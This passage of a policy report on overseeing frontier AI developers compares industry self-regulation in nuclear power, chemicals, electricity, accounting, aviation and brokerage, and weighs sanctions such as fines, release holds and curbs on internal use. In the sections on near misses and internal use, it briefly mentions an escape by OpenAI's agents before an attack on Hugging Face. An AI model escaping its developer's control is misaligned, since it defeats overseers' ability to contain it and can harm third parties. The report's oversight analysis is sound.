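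Wang's case was different. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the letter says that the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's models.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. OpenAI may have had good grounds under its policies, and employees who deal with evaluators should not be free to share whatever they like. But if Korbak has accurately described what OpenAI told him, those employees now have a strong reason to say as little as possible. Even if he hasn't, they may still conclude from the little OpenAI has said that they should keep quiet. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which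 would help whichever account is correct.

They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but that has not happened. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors who would work inside the company. Apollo will have a team of six there for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Altman had promised in September to give evaluators employee-like access. Many safety researchers think the program falls far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

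The terms give Apollo some protection. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule is stricter for what Apollo learns in conversations with OpenAI staff, which it can't publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

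Confirming an employee's claim with the developer could keep an evaluator from publishing a mistake as fact, but it could also show managers who raised the problem, since few people may know about it. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a violation to the Attorney General, but answering an evaluator's questions is not the same as reporting a violation. Anthropic proposes banning retaliation against people who report in good faith to the government or "other appropriate recipients". Lawmakers could name independent evaluators among those recipients, so that employees would be protected without going to the authorities first.

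## Has industry-run oversight worked in other industries?

Industry-run oversight has worked best where a regulator or insurer could act on what the inspectors found, and worst where a company could ignore the inspectors without consequence. Six American arrangements illustrate this pattern.

| Industry | Who did the checking | What they could do | Who stood behind them | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
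| Nuclear power | A body run by the plant owners | Grade plants; suspend a member | A federal regulator and a shared insurer | Large safety gains, but no comparison group |
| Chemicals | The companies themselves, until 2002 | Expel a member, though the association had expelled none by 2000 | Nobody | Members cut pollution no faster than non-members |
| Electricity | A supervised industry body, since 2007 | Fine companies | A federal regulator | No repeat of the 2003 blackout, but slow to require protection against cold |
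| Accounting | Rival firms, until 2002 | Recommend improvements | The SEC, at a distance | Enron's auditor passed its last review |
| Aviation | Boeing employees acting for the regulator | Withhold approval | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Two crashes that killed 346 people |
| Brokerage | FINRA and its predecessor | Fine, suspend or expel brokers | The SEC | Missed price-fixing and the Madoff fraud |

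### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to police its own standards of excellence, and by December the plant owners had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant has belonged to it since, according to INPO's chapter in the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. INPO has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and a staff of roughly 375, including people on loan from the industry.

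The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that a team of about 20 inspected each plant every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then graded it from 1 (best) to 5.

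Once a year INPO's president took the chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

Bad grades also cost plant owners money. Their shared insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees INPO's assessments and charges less for the best plants. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its coverage. The Price-Anderson Act also makes the owners share liability for a major accident. Devanney, a pro-nuclear blogger, argues that this shared liability made them insure each other and drove them to create INPO.

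INPO showed its influence at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees sleeping on the job, and were dissatisfied with the owner's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

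INPO could not have closed the plant itself. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that INPO has no legal authority over its members. At the time, NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not keep copies or base enforcement on them. INPO's policy is now to make sure the NRC learns of any reportable violation that a plant has not reported. Plant staff can therefore speak fairly freely to INPO, but their employer can't use INPO's confidentiality to hide a violation.

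The arrangement has drawbacks for the public, because a good private inspector can lead the regulator to do less. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC had also cut one type of special inspection from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work.

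American nuclear plants became safer. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of collective radiation accidents since the 1980s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every owner joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that INPO inspected some plants with too little rigor and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

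The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, is also changing. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, reports that the government has told it to make sweeping revisions to its licensing rules so that it can work faster.

### Chemicals

The chemical industry ran its program, Responsible Care, without a regulator or insurer to enforce it. The industry's main US trade association adopted the program in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for reducing pollution, assessed its own progress, and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

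*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program had reduced pollution. It used the toxic emissions data that factories must report to the federal government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. The number of companies in the program rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

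Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Their yearly improvement was 0.045 smaller, on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, but the comparison with non-members does not support crediting Responsible Care for the decline.

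The evidence that the program failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than their rivals.

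Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. For each plant, they predicted whether the company was a member partly from features of its other plants. For example, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make a company readier to join without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and plant size, was 7–9% higher than it would have been without membership.

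Membership may even have helped poor performers by making them look like everyone else. The association invited the public to "track us", but when the consumer group PIRG (1998) phoned 187 member facilities, it could not reach anyone to answer its questions at 72 of them.

These results cover the period before 2002, when the program began requiring outside certification. That year the industry answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Unlike the early Responsible Care program, the White House accord requires an outside auditor, but it too sets no penalty for a company that ignores the audit results.

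### Electricity

The electricity industry added penalties to an existing voluntary system. For decades, utilities wrote reliability standards through the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), but NERC could not fine anyone for ignoring them. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down. Operators failed to contain the problem, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The two governments' joint investigation found several violations of NERC's standards and recommended making the standards mandatory.

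Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the first enforceable standards in 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its regional partners inspect companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review. North America had no cascading blackout as large as the 2003 one in the two decades that followed it, although better equipment and training may also be part of the reason.

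NERC was slower to act on cold weather. After a freeze disabled power plants in Texas in 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended protecting plants against the cold. NERC issued a voluntary guideline, and many plant owners did too little. In February 2021 a worse freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and more than 200 people died. NERC's first mandatory cold-weather standard took effect in 2023, 12 years after the 2011 freeze.

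Companies vote on NERC's draft standards, and protecting power plants costs many of them money at the same time. This supports the worry that an AI body would be reluctant to adopt a rule that delayed every developer's next model. It also supports Thomas's proposal to let the supervisor write a rule itself, which FERC could not do for NERC in 2011.

### Accounting

From the late 1970s, accounting firms that audited public companies had a rival firm review their work every three years, and they usually chose the reviewer. None of the largest firms ever failed a review. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report. The report came out around the time Enron, one of Andersen's biggest clients, collapsed in an accounting scandal.

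The audit firms that reviewed each other had good reasons to be lenient. A few large firms dominated the market, so a firm that criticized a rival harshly could expect the same treatment later. Exposing serious flaws in a rival's audits could also damage confidence in the whole profession. Reviewers mostly checked whether a firm had suitable procedures, which is a poor way to find out whether its partners are giving in to an important client.

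A board with members from outside the profession oversaw the reviews, but the profession paid for it. In 2000, when the board planned special reviews of whether firms were independent of their clients, the profession's representatives refused to fund them.

Congress replaced the system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints its five members, and no more than two can be accountants. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the board, so the audit firms it inspects can't cut its budget. The board has its own inspectors and can fine an audit firm or bar it from auditing public companies.

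The new board finds far more problems. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, though they deliberately choose risky ones. But the board needs staff who understand auditing, and many of them come from the audit firms or later join them. KPMG recruited former board staff and used leaked information to learn which of its audits the board would inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty.

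### Aviation

The FAA has long let employees of aircraft makers approve some of their employer's work on the agency's behalf. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission praised this in 2011 as a good example of government and industry sharing experts. Delegation gives a regulator access to people it couldn't afford to hire, and flying became much safer while the FAA used it.

Boeing's 737 MAX showed the danger of delegating oversight to the manufacturer. The plane had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and the software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Congressional and government investigators found that the FAA had at first delegated about a third of the plane's certification plans to Boeing, but nearly nine-tenths by late 2016. Boeing had also made the software more powerful during development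 without making sure that everyone at the FAA who needed to know about the change understood it.

A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". At least four Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

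Congress kept the system but passed a law in 2020 that gives the FAA a say in who represents it and forbids company managers to interfere with the representatives' work. The safety officers in Thomas's plan would also work for the companies they check, though they could warn the AI body's board directly. The body would still have to repeat some of their tests, because officers may keep quiet about a bad result, as the Boeing representatives did.

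### Brokerage

FINRA, the usual model for an AI body, has strong penalties and a government supervisor, but neither has prevented serious failures. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that Nasdaq dealers, who quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar, almost never used odd eighths for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they studied. The gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices was therefore usually at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5, and investors paid the difference.

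FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, regulated dealers and owned Nasdaq. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the market properly and that dealers had too much influence over it. The association then separated its regulatory work from running the market. Thomas notes that the SEC also required the association to give the public seats on its board.

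Bernie Madoff's fraud came to light in 2008, when customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. FINRA, an industry body, had inspected Madoff's brokerage firm repeatedly. In a 2009 review, FINRA said it lacked authority over the investment-advice business where the fraud took place, but admitted that its examiners had missed chances to notice it. The SEC, a government agency, had that authority and had received detailed warnings for years, yet it missed the fraud too. A government agency would not necessarily have done better than an industry body.

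Madoff was a former chairman of Nasdaq, and his firm was one of the largest dealers in the market. Inspectors were already watching the firm, but they did not check its claims against outside records of its trades and assets. Thomas thinks Madoff could hide because there were thousands of brokers to watch, but an AI inspector who relied on a developer's own summaries could make the same mistake with only one company to watch.

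Abolitionists object that self-regulatory organizations, which the Washington Examiner has called an "administrative state inside the administrative state", use government powers without being open or accountable to the public. Thomas replies that the SEC has compared the system with alternatives and repeatedly concluded that self-regulation's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. But the SEC has an interest in that conclusion, because without FINRA it would have to find the money and staff to do FINRA's work. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

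In a commentary, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the industry's expertise is useful but doubts that one body can keep its independence. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted stock exchanges to lead while the government held its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door". After repeated failures, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. Cato expects the government to gain similar control over an AI body that can block releases, and the body would then lose the speed that justified it.

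Cato would therefore create several private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field. The federal cybersecurity agency would supervise the body for hacking, and the health department the one for biology. But a general-purpose model could need approval from several bodies, which would also compete for the same few experts. It is also unclear which existing agency would take on loss of control.

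### What an AI body would need

An industry-run body for AI would need a way to penalize failure. The nuclear industry's body, INPO, has weak formal powers, but a bad grade from it can raise a plant's insurance bill, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close the plant. AI developers have no shared insurer and don't need a federal license. If Congress created an AI body without changing either of those facts, it would have to give the body its own penalties and a supervisor willing to uphold them. Voluntary review would be a poor substitute for penalties. The oil spill commission cites a voluntary SEC program, begun in 2004, that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it during the 2008 crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

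A similar body for AI could work with only a dozen members, since INPO has just 22. But when utilities founded INPO, regulation limited competition between them, so they could help a struggling plant without losing customers to it. AI developers compete intensely. They share some risk, because an accident at one could lead the government to restrict them all, as OpenAI's delayed release after the Fable 5 order suggests. Still, a developer may gain more from a rival's delay than it loses from damage to the industry's reputation. Making developers share the cost of a catastrophe, as Weil suggests, would bring them closer to the position of nuclear operators.

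Peer inspection would be difficult in such a race. An engineer from one developer could learn a rival's training methods while inspecting it, and might later work on a competing model. With so few companies, inspectors would also know, as the accounting firms did, that the company they judged could soon judge theirs. Both problems support Thomas's plan to keep loaned engineers out of enforcement.

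Secret technology would also make it harder to share lessons. Nuclear plants use a small number of well-known designs, and INPO can remove a plant's name from a report before sending it to the others. With a dozen AI developers, rivals could often guess which one had a particular failure. Michael Bromwich, who headed the US offshore drilling regulator, warned the oil spill commission that oil companies might resist inspections that exposed their confidential technology. An AI body could share technical details with its supervisor but not with its members. The supervisor would need to see the kind of information that the Boeing representatives kept from the FAA.

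The shortage of past accidents is harder to overcome. Nuclear operators report equipment faults and other small failures, so INPO can look for patterns before a disaster. AI developers also have near misses, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents before the attack on Hugging Face, and an industry body could require its members to report them. The body would learn less about biological weapons, where smaller accidents might not precede a disaster. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that it certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's performance on one day. They also want it to state plainly that confidence in early results is only provisional.

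The AI body would have to stay out of lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the offshore drilling standards that the government adopted, while also campaigning against stricter regulation. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. INPO avoids legislative and media work to promote nuclear power, partly to protect its credibility. If Congress made the Frontier Model Forum the AI body, it could impose a similar rule.

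Outsiders also need data that the industry doesn't control. Researchers used public emissions records to test Responsible Care, and public share prices exposed the dealers on Nasdaq. If every large developer had to join an AI body, researchers would have no comparison group, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out for programs in other concentrated industries. Researchers could still follow trends if the body published incident counts, results from repeated tests and the number of findings its supervisor overturned. Joseph Hoefer proposes in the Washington Examiner that any compulsory AI body expire after five years unless Congress renews it. Lawmakers would need figures like these to decide whether to renew it.

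## What could be done to a developer that fails a check?

A developer that fails a check could face anything from more testing to a ban on releasing new models. The 2026 proposals list most of the possible sanctions but rarely set amounts or match a sanction to a particular failure. For the largest developers, a delayed release could easily cost more than the daily fines in current US bills.

### The range of sanctions

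| Sanction | What it involves | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | Another round of tests for a borderline model | Thomas, for the SRO to impose |
| Required fixes | The developer corrects the problem | Thomas, through a settlement; Google, before an audit report becomes final; Hassabis, for critical flaws found after release |
| Stricter monitoring | Closer checks on a repeat offender | Thomas, for the SRO to impose |
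| Publication | The public learns of the finding | OpenAI; Anthropic, through the evaluator's published review |
| Fines | The developer pays for each violation, or for each day it continues | Thomas, for the supervisor to impose; Anthropic; the FRONTIER Act |
| Hold on release | The model stays off the market until it passes | Thomas; Hassabis, after a voluntary stage |
| Suspension after release | The developer withdraws or restricts a model already in use | Thomas, for the supervisor to impose; Anthropic, in extreme cases |
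| Ban on further models | The developer can't release anything new until it corrects its violations | Anthropic |
| Expulsion | The developer loses its membership of the industry body | FINRA can expel brokers, but the AI proposals do not develop the idea |

Thomas divides enforcement by severity. The SRO would examine developers and impose the lighter sanctions, while the supervisor would concentrate on major violations that called for large fines or the suspension of a released model. The supervisor could also act against a member directly, which would give an SRO that wanted to keep control of a case a reason to act first.

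Each week of extra testing delays the developer by a week, because under Thomas's rules it can't use a model until the model passes. Extra testing is still sensible when chance could explain the result, as when a model solves 54 of 100 tasks and the limit is 50%.

Anthropic would let the agency seek fines from a developer that skipped a required evaluation, failed to publish a safety framework or did not report an incident. These fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. Releasing a model with inadequately controlled risks could bring a separate fine. The ban on further models suits a developer that has neglected its paperwork, because it can end the ban by publishing the missing report. The ban suits a dangerous product less well, because the model that caused the problem would stay on sale unless the agency also restricted access to it, which Anthropic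 reserves for extreme cases.

The main sanction Hassabis proposes is to keep a model that fails off the US market once passing becomes compulsory. He doesn't describe a lesser penalty for a model that narrowly fails. His proposed standards body could also coordinate a slowdown among all frontier developers if the danger were serious enough, which would restrict even companies that had passed every test.

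Several Senate proposals would use fines or a hold on release:

- S. 2938 would ban the deployment of an advanced AI system unless its developer took part in an Energy Department testing program. The text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation.
- Senator Mark Warner's bill would make developers give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists a fine of at least $100,000 a day while a non-compliant model remains available. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the developer would not need approval or have to fix what the tests found. The fine would therefore punish a developer for withholding a model, but not for releasing one that had done badly.
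- A draft from Senate negotiators would have let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Publishing the finding costs much less than imposing any of these measures. It works best when customers, investors or courts respond. The checker would normally have to leave out the details of a successful attack, since other people could repeat it.

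### Would fines deter a large developer?

The penalty of $1 million a day in S. 2938 would probably not hurt Anthropic much. The company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The trade publication Biometric Update, however, wrote that the penalty would "bite even the sector's largest companies".

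| Fine | Total | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 for one day | $100,000 | 47 seconds |
| $1 million, once | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | 4 hours |
| $10 million a day for 30 days | $300 million | 1.6 days |
| 3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate | $2 billion | 11 days |

The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for most offenses. The maximum would rise to $10 million a day, about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue, for violating an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. Several violations at once would multiply either maximum, though a court could impose less.

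Profit is a better guide than revenue to how much a fine would hurt. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating margin was 15% after the company excluded stock-based pay and some charitable costs. On that measure it made about $28 million a day, so a fine of $10 million a day would take more than a third of its profit, and a fine of $1 million a day would take less than 4%. With those costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. It could still afford either fine, because its cash, short-term investments and available credit came to $146.6 billion, enough to cover $10 million a day for 40 years.

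A developer deciding whether to break a rule would also consider what it could gain. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, or $18.5 million a day. Waiting 30 days for approval would cost the company about $550 million in sales. If it released the model anyway, its fines over those 30 days would total $30 million at $1 million a day, or $300 million at $10 million a day. Either amount would be less than the extra revenue.

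The result changes if serving the new customers is expensive. At a 15% margin, the extra sales would bring in only about $2.8 million a day in profit. A fine of $10 million a day would then deter the company if it were certain to be imposed, but a fine of $1 million a day still would not. If the company expected the authorities to fine it in only one case out of five, the expected cost of the larger fine would fall to $2 million a day, and breaking the rule would be profitable again.

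These figures leave out the customers a developer might lose to a faster rival, which would make an early release more tempting, and the lawsuits and damage to its reputation that would make one less tempting.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a rough idea of what a suspension costs a developer. It lasted about 19 days, in a quarter when Anthropic took in about $127 million a day. If the two models would have added 10% to that, the company lost about $240 million in sales, though the real figure is not public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says its older models stayed available. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company planned to bring Fable 5 back gradually, so the losses probably continued a little after the order ended.

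Anthropic evidently sees a longer-lasting risk. It warned investors in its share-sale prospectus that similar restrictions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Yet its revenue rose 47% in the quarter after the suspension.

Holding back a model therefore gives a regulator much more leverage than a fine of $1 million a day, but it also does more damage when the regulator is wrong. A regulator can refund a mistaken fine but can't give a developer back a lost month. Customers also lose the use of the model during that time.

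### Fines based on revenue

Fines that scale with revenue, as Anthropic proposes and EU law already allows, would come closer to the cost of a delay. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly revenue would be about $2 billion, more than three times the sales lost in the 30-day example.

This kind of fine is weaker against a growing company if the law bases it on last year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $5.6 billion a year at that rate. A fine of 3% of that would be $168 million, less than the company now takes in on an average day. A law could avoid this by using revenue from the most recent quarter.

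A fine set as a percentage of global revenue would be small for a research company with a powerful model and almost no sales. Lawmakers could instead set a minimum fine or base the fine on the company's spending on AI development. Google and Meta could pay far more than Anthropic for the same violation, even if they earned less from AI, because their global revenue includes advertising. Anthropic's framework uses AI revenue to decide which developers to cover but global revenue to set their penalties, so it would favor companies that, like Anthropic, sell little besides AI.

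### Models used only inside the company

A ban on sales does not stop a developer from using a model itself. Hassabis would require a model to pass before it is deployed in the US market, but that requirement doesn't clearly cover internal use. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else. The bill would separately require developers' safety frameworks to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and an emergency order could restrict that use.

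Developers have strong reasons to use their best models to build better ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) describes this as Anthropic's core business plan. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A developer that could not sell a new model might use more computing power to run it for research. A sales ban would make customers safer from misuse, but it would do nothing to prevent an escape like the one before the attack on Hugging Face, which involved experimental models.

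Thomas's plan to test internal models depends on the checker knowing they exist. So does Anthropic's plan, under which developers would include an internal model in their risk reports if it was substantially riskier than the ones they sold. Anyone can see that a product is on sale, but a checker would need training records, computing logs or a willing employee to find an internal model.

Thomas's rule would also need to distinguish testing from use, because a developer has to run a model to find out whether it is safe. For example, a regulator could allow tests on isolated computers but forbid the company to use the model to write its software or to give it internet access. To enforce this, the regulator would need regular access to the company's systems. A full ban on internal use could be a heavier sanction than a ban on sales, since it might slow the development of every later model.

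### Published weights

No sanction can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. A suspension order could make the developer remove its own copy, but other people would keep theirs. A fine might discourage the next release, but it would not make the published model safer.

The check therefore has to come before a model's weights are published. Biometric Update notes that the deployment ban in S. 2938 covers open-source releases. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to issue a new transparency report by the time it published them, but no one would have to approve the report.

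Thomas proposes a registry of tested open-weight models. The duty to comply would fall on the businesses that run the models, because he thinks the developers have no incentive to do so. If a model failed, someone could submit a version with proposed fixes and pay for another test. A business that falsely stated it had not weakened the safeguards would face a penalty.

A registry could influence a bank or a hospital, but a criminal running a model on private servers would ignore it. Removing a model after someone found a new danger would also affect law-abiding users first, including security teams that use it to find flaws in their own systems.

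Checking the businesses' statements would be difficult too. One open-weight model can have thousands of modified versions, and a small amount of further training can weaken its safeguards. The supervisor could test a sample of these versions, or require cloud companies to look for unregistered models. To find them, cloud companies would have to inspect what their customers were running, which many customers would resist for privacy and security reasons.

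### Foreign developers

A foreign developer with no staff or property in the United States could ignore an American fine, but it would find it harder to ignore the loss of its American business customers. Thomas's certification rule for foreign models would therefore bind cloud hosts, resellers and companies that build products on the models, all of which American courts can reach.

The rule would do less about individuals who use the developer's own foreign website, or about overseas branches of American firms that buy access locally. It would not affect attackers in other countries. Thomas expects the rule to reach most business use, which he says accounts for much of the risk. That may be true of accidents and careless use, but criminals and hostile governments are the least likely to go through an approved American host.

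### Members who can leave

A sanction also fails if the developer can leave the body that imposed it. Google would make every frontier developer a member, but its president of global affairs calls the audits "voluntary" (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). If they stayed voluntary, a developer that disliked a finding could decline the next audit, and Google's paper sets no penalty for doing so.

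Hassabis suggests that the title "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige, which might attract members during the voluntary stage of his plan. The best-known developers need the title least, because customers already know that their models are powerful. A voluntary body could write fines into its membership contract and require several months' notice before a company left. The notice period would stop a developer from resigning to avoid a decision it expected to lose, but the developer could still leave before its next model.

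Expulsion has the same weakness. Expulsion from FINRA is a severe penalty because a brokerage firm must be a member to do business with the public. Expelling a developer from a voluntary AI body would free it from the rules. Under Thomas's compulsory system, the law would have to bar an expelled company from operating a frontier model. Otherwise the company would keep its model and no longer have to answer to the SRO.

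### What the government could enforce without a new law

The more ambitious sanctions need legislation, but the Senate negotiations soon ran into trouble. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by the end of September it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. The White House accord sets no penalties, so it can't substitute for legislation.

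The government could instead refuse to buy from developers that ignored CAISI-approved tests, as Thomas suggests. The administration has already shown it can cut off a supplier quickly. In February Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to the company's prospectus. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off them, Fortune (2026) reports.

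Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue rose about 144% in the second quarter, after the ban was ordered. A developer with strong private demand could so afford to lose federal customers, although a contractor that relied on them could not. A ban would also deny agencies models they might need. Because the administration had cut off Anthropic during a dispute over military uses, developers might doubt that a purchasing ban was about safety. A published standard that applied to every supplier would help reduce that doubt.

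Thomas would combine the purchasing rule with a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. Developers could promise to run common tests and hold back any model that failed. They would need the agreement's antitrust exemption, because competitors who jointly agree to delay their products could otherwise be sued. Thomas expects companies to join early so they can influence standards that may later become compulsory. But the government could not use the agreement to fine a developer that refused to sign it, and would have to rely on the purchasing rule to pressure that company.

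Export controls are much faster and more forceful, as the June order showed. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators demanded answers about this approach. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) criticizes the government's unpredictable actions and its unclear standards for judging national-security risk.

Export controls are also a poor fit for most safety failures because they restrict only foreigners' access. Everyone lost access to Fable 5 under the June order only because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality. A developer that could check might comply with a similar order and still offer an unsafe model to every American customer.

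## How does FINRA decide disputed cases, and could an AI body lawfully do the same?

FINRA settles most of its disciplinary cases by agreement. A firm that refuses to settle can take its case to a FINRA hearing panel, then to FINRA's appeals council, the SEC and finally a federal court of appeals. One brokerage firm has been fighting its case this way since 2019 and has argued in court that the system is unconstitutional. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would face similar constitutional arguments.

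### The stages of a case

| Stage | Who decides | What they ask | Is the sanction on hold? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | FINRA examiners | Does the firm seem to have broken a rule? | No sanction yet | At least one visit every four years |
| Investigation | FINRA's enforcement lawyers | Does the evidence justify charges? | No sanction yet | No fixed limit |
| Settlement | The firm and the lawyers, with approval from a separate FINRA office | Does the penalty fit FINRA's guidelines? | No, and the firm gives up its appeal | Before or after the complaint |
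| Complaint | The enforcement lawyers file it | Which rules did the firm allegedly break? | No sanction yet | 25 days to answer |
| Hearing panel | One FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry | Is it more likely than not that the firm broke the rules? | Normally yes, if someone appeals within 25 days | 60 days to draft a decision after deliberations |
| National Adjudicatory Council (NAC) | A FINRA committee | The same question, looking afresh at the record | Normally yes, until the NAC decides | No fixed limit |
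| SEC | The commissioners | The same question, and whether the sanction is excessive | Yes for fines, suspensions and most expulsions of firms; no for bars on individuals | 30 days to apply, then no fixed limit |
| Court of appeals | Federal judges | Does substantial evidence support the SEC's facts, and did it get the law right? | Only if the SEC or the court orders it | 60 days to petition |

Most problems never lead to a complaint. Examiners often close a small matter once the firm has fixed it, and FINRA (2026) says it aims to deal with risks before disciplinary action is necessary. If the enforcement lawyers plan to bring charges, they usually tell the firm first and let it respond in writing.

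The firm can then settle without admitting or denying liability, but it has to consent to findings that it broke the rules. According to FINRA's *Guide to the Disciplinary Hearing Process*, a firm that settles after a complaint also waives its rights to a hearing and an appeal. The best available figure for how often this happens comes from BenefitsPRO's *Study says it's sometimes best to fight regulators* (2014), which reports a law firm's finding that advisors settled 90% of the cases brought by the SEC or FINRA. Among those who fought their cases before the regulators' internal tribunals in 2013, 46% got the charges dismissed or reduced. Both figures are old and combine the two regulators, so FINRA's own current rates may be different.

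FINRA's *Key Statistics* counts 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024, including settlements and minor violations, but doesn't give the share that settled or the results of appeals. FINRA barred 182 people and expelled four firms that year. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found that they fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), while fines, restitution and repaid profits rose from $87 million to $154 million.

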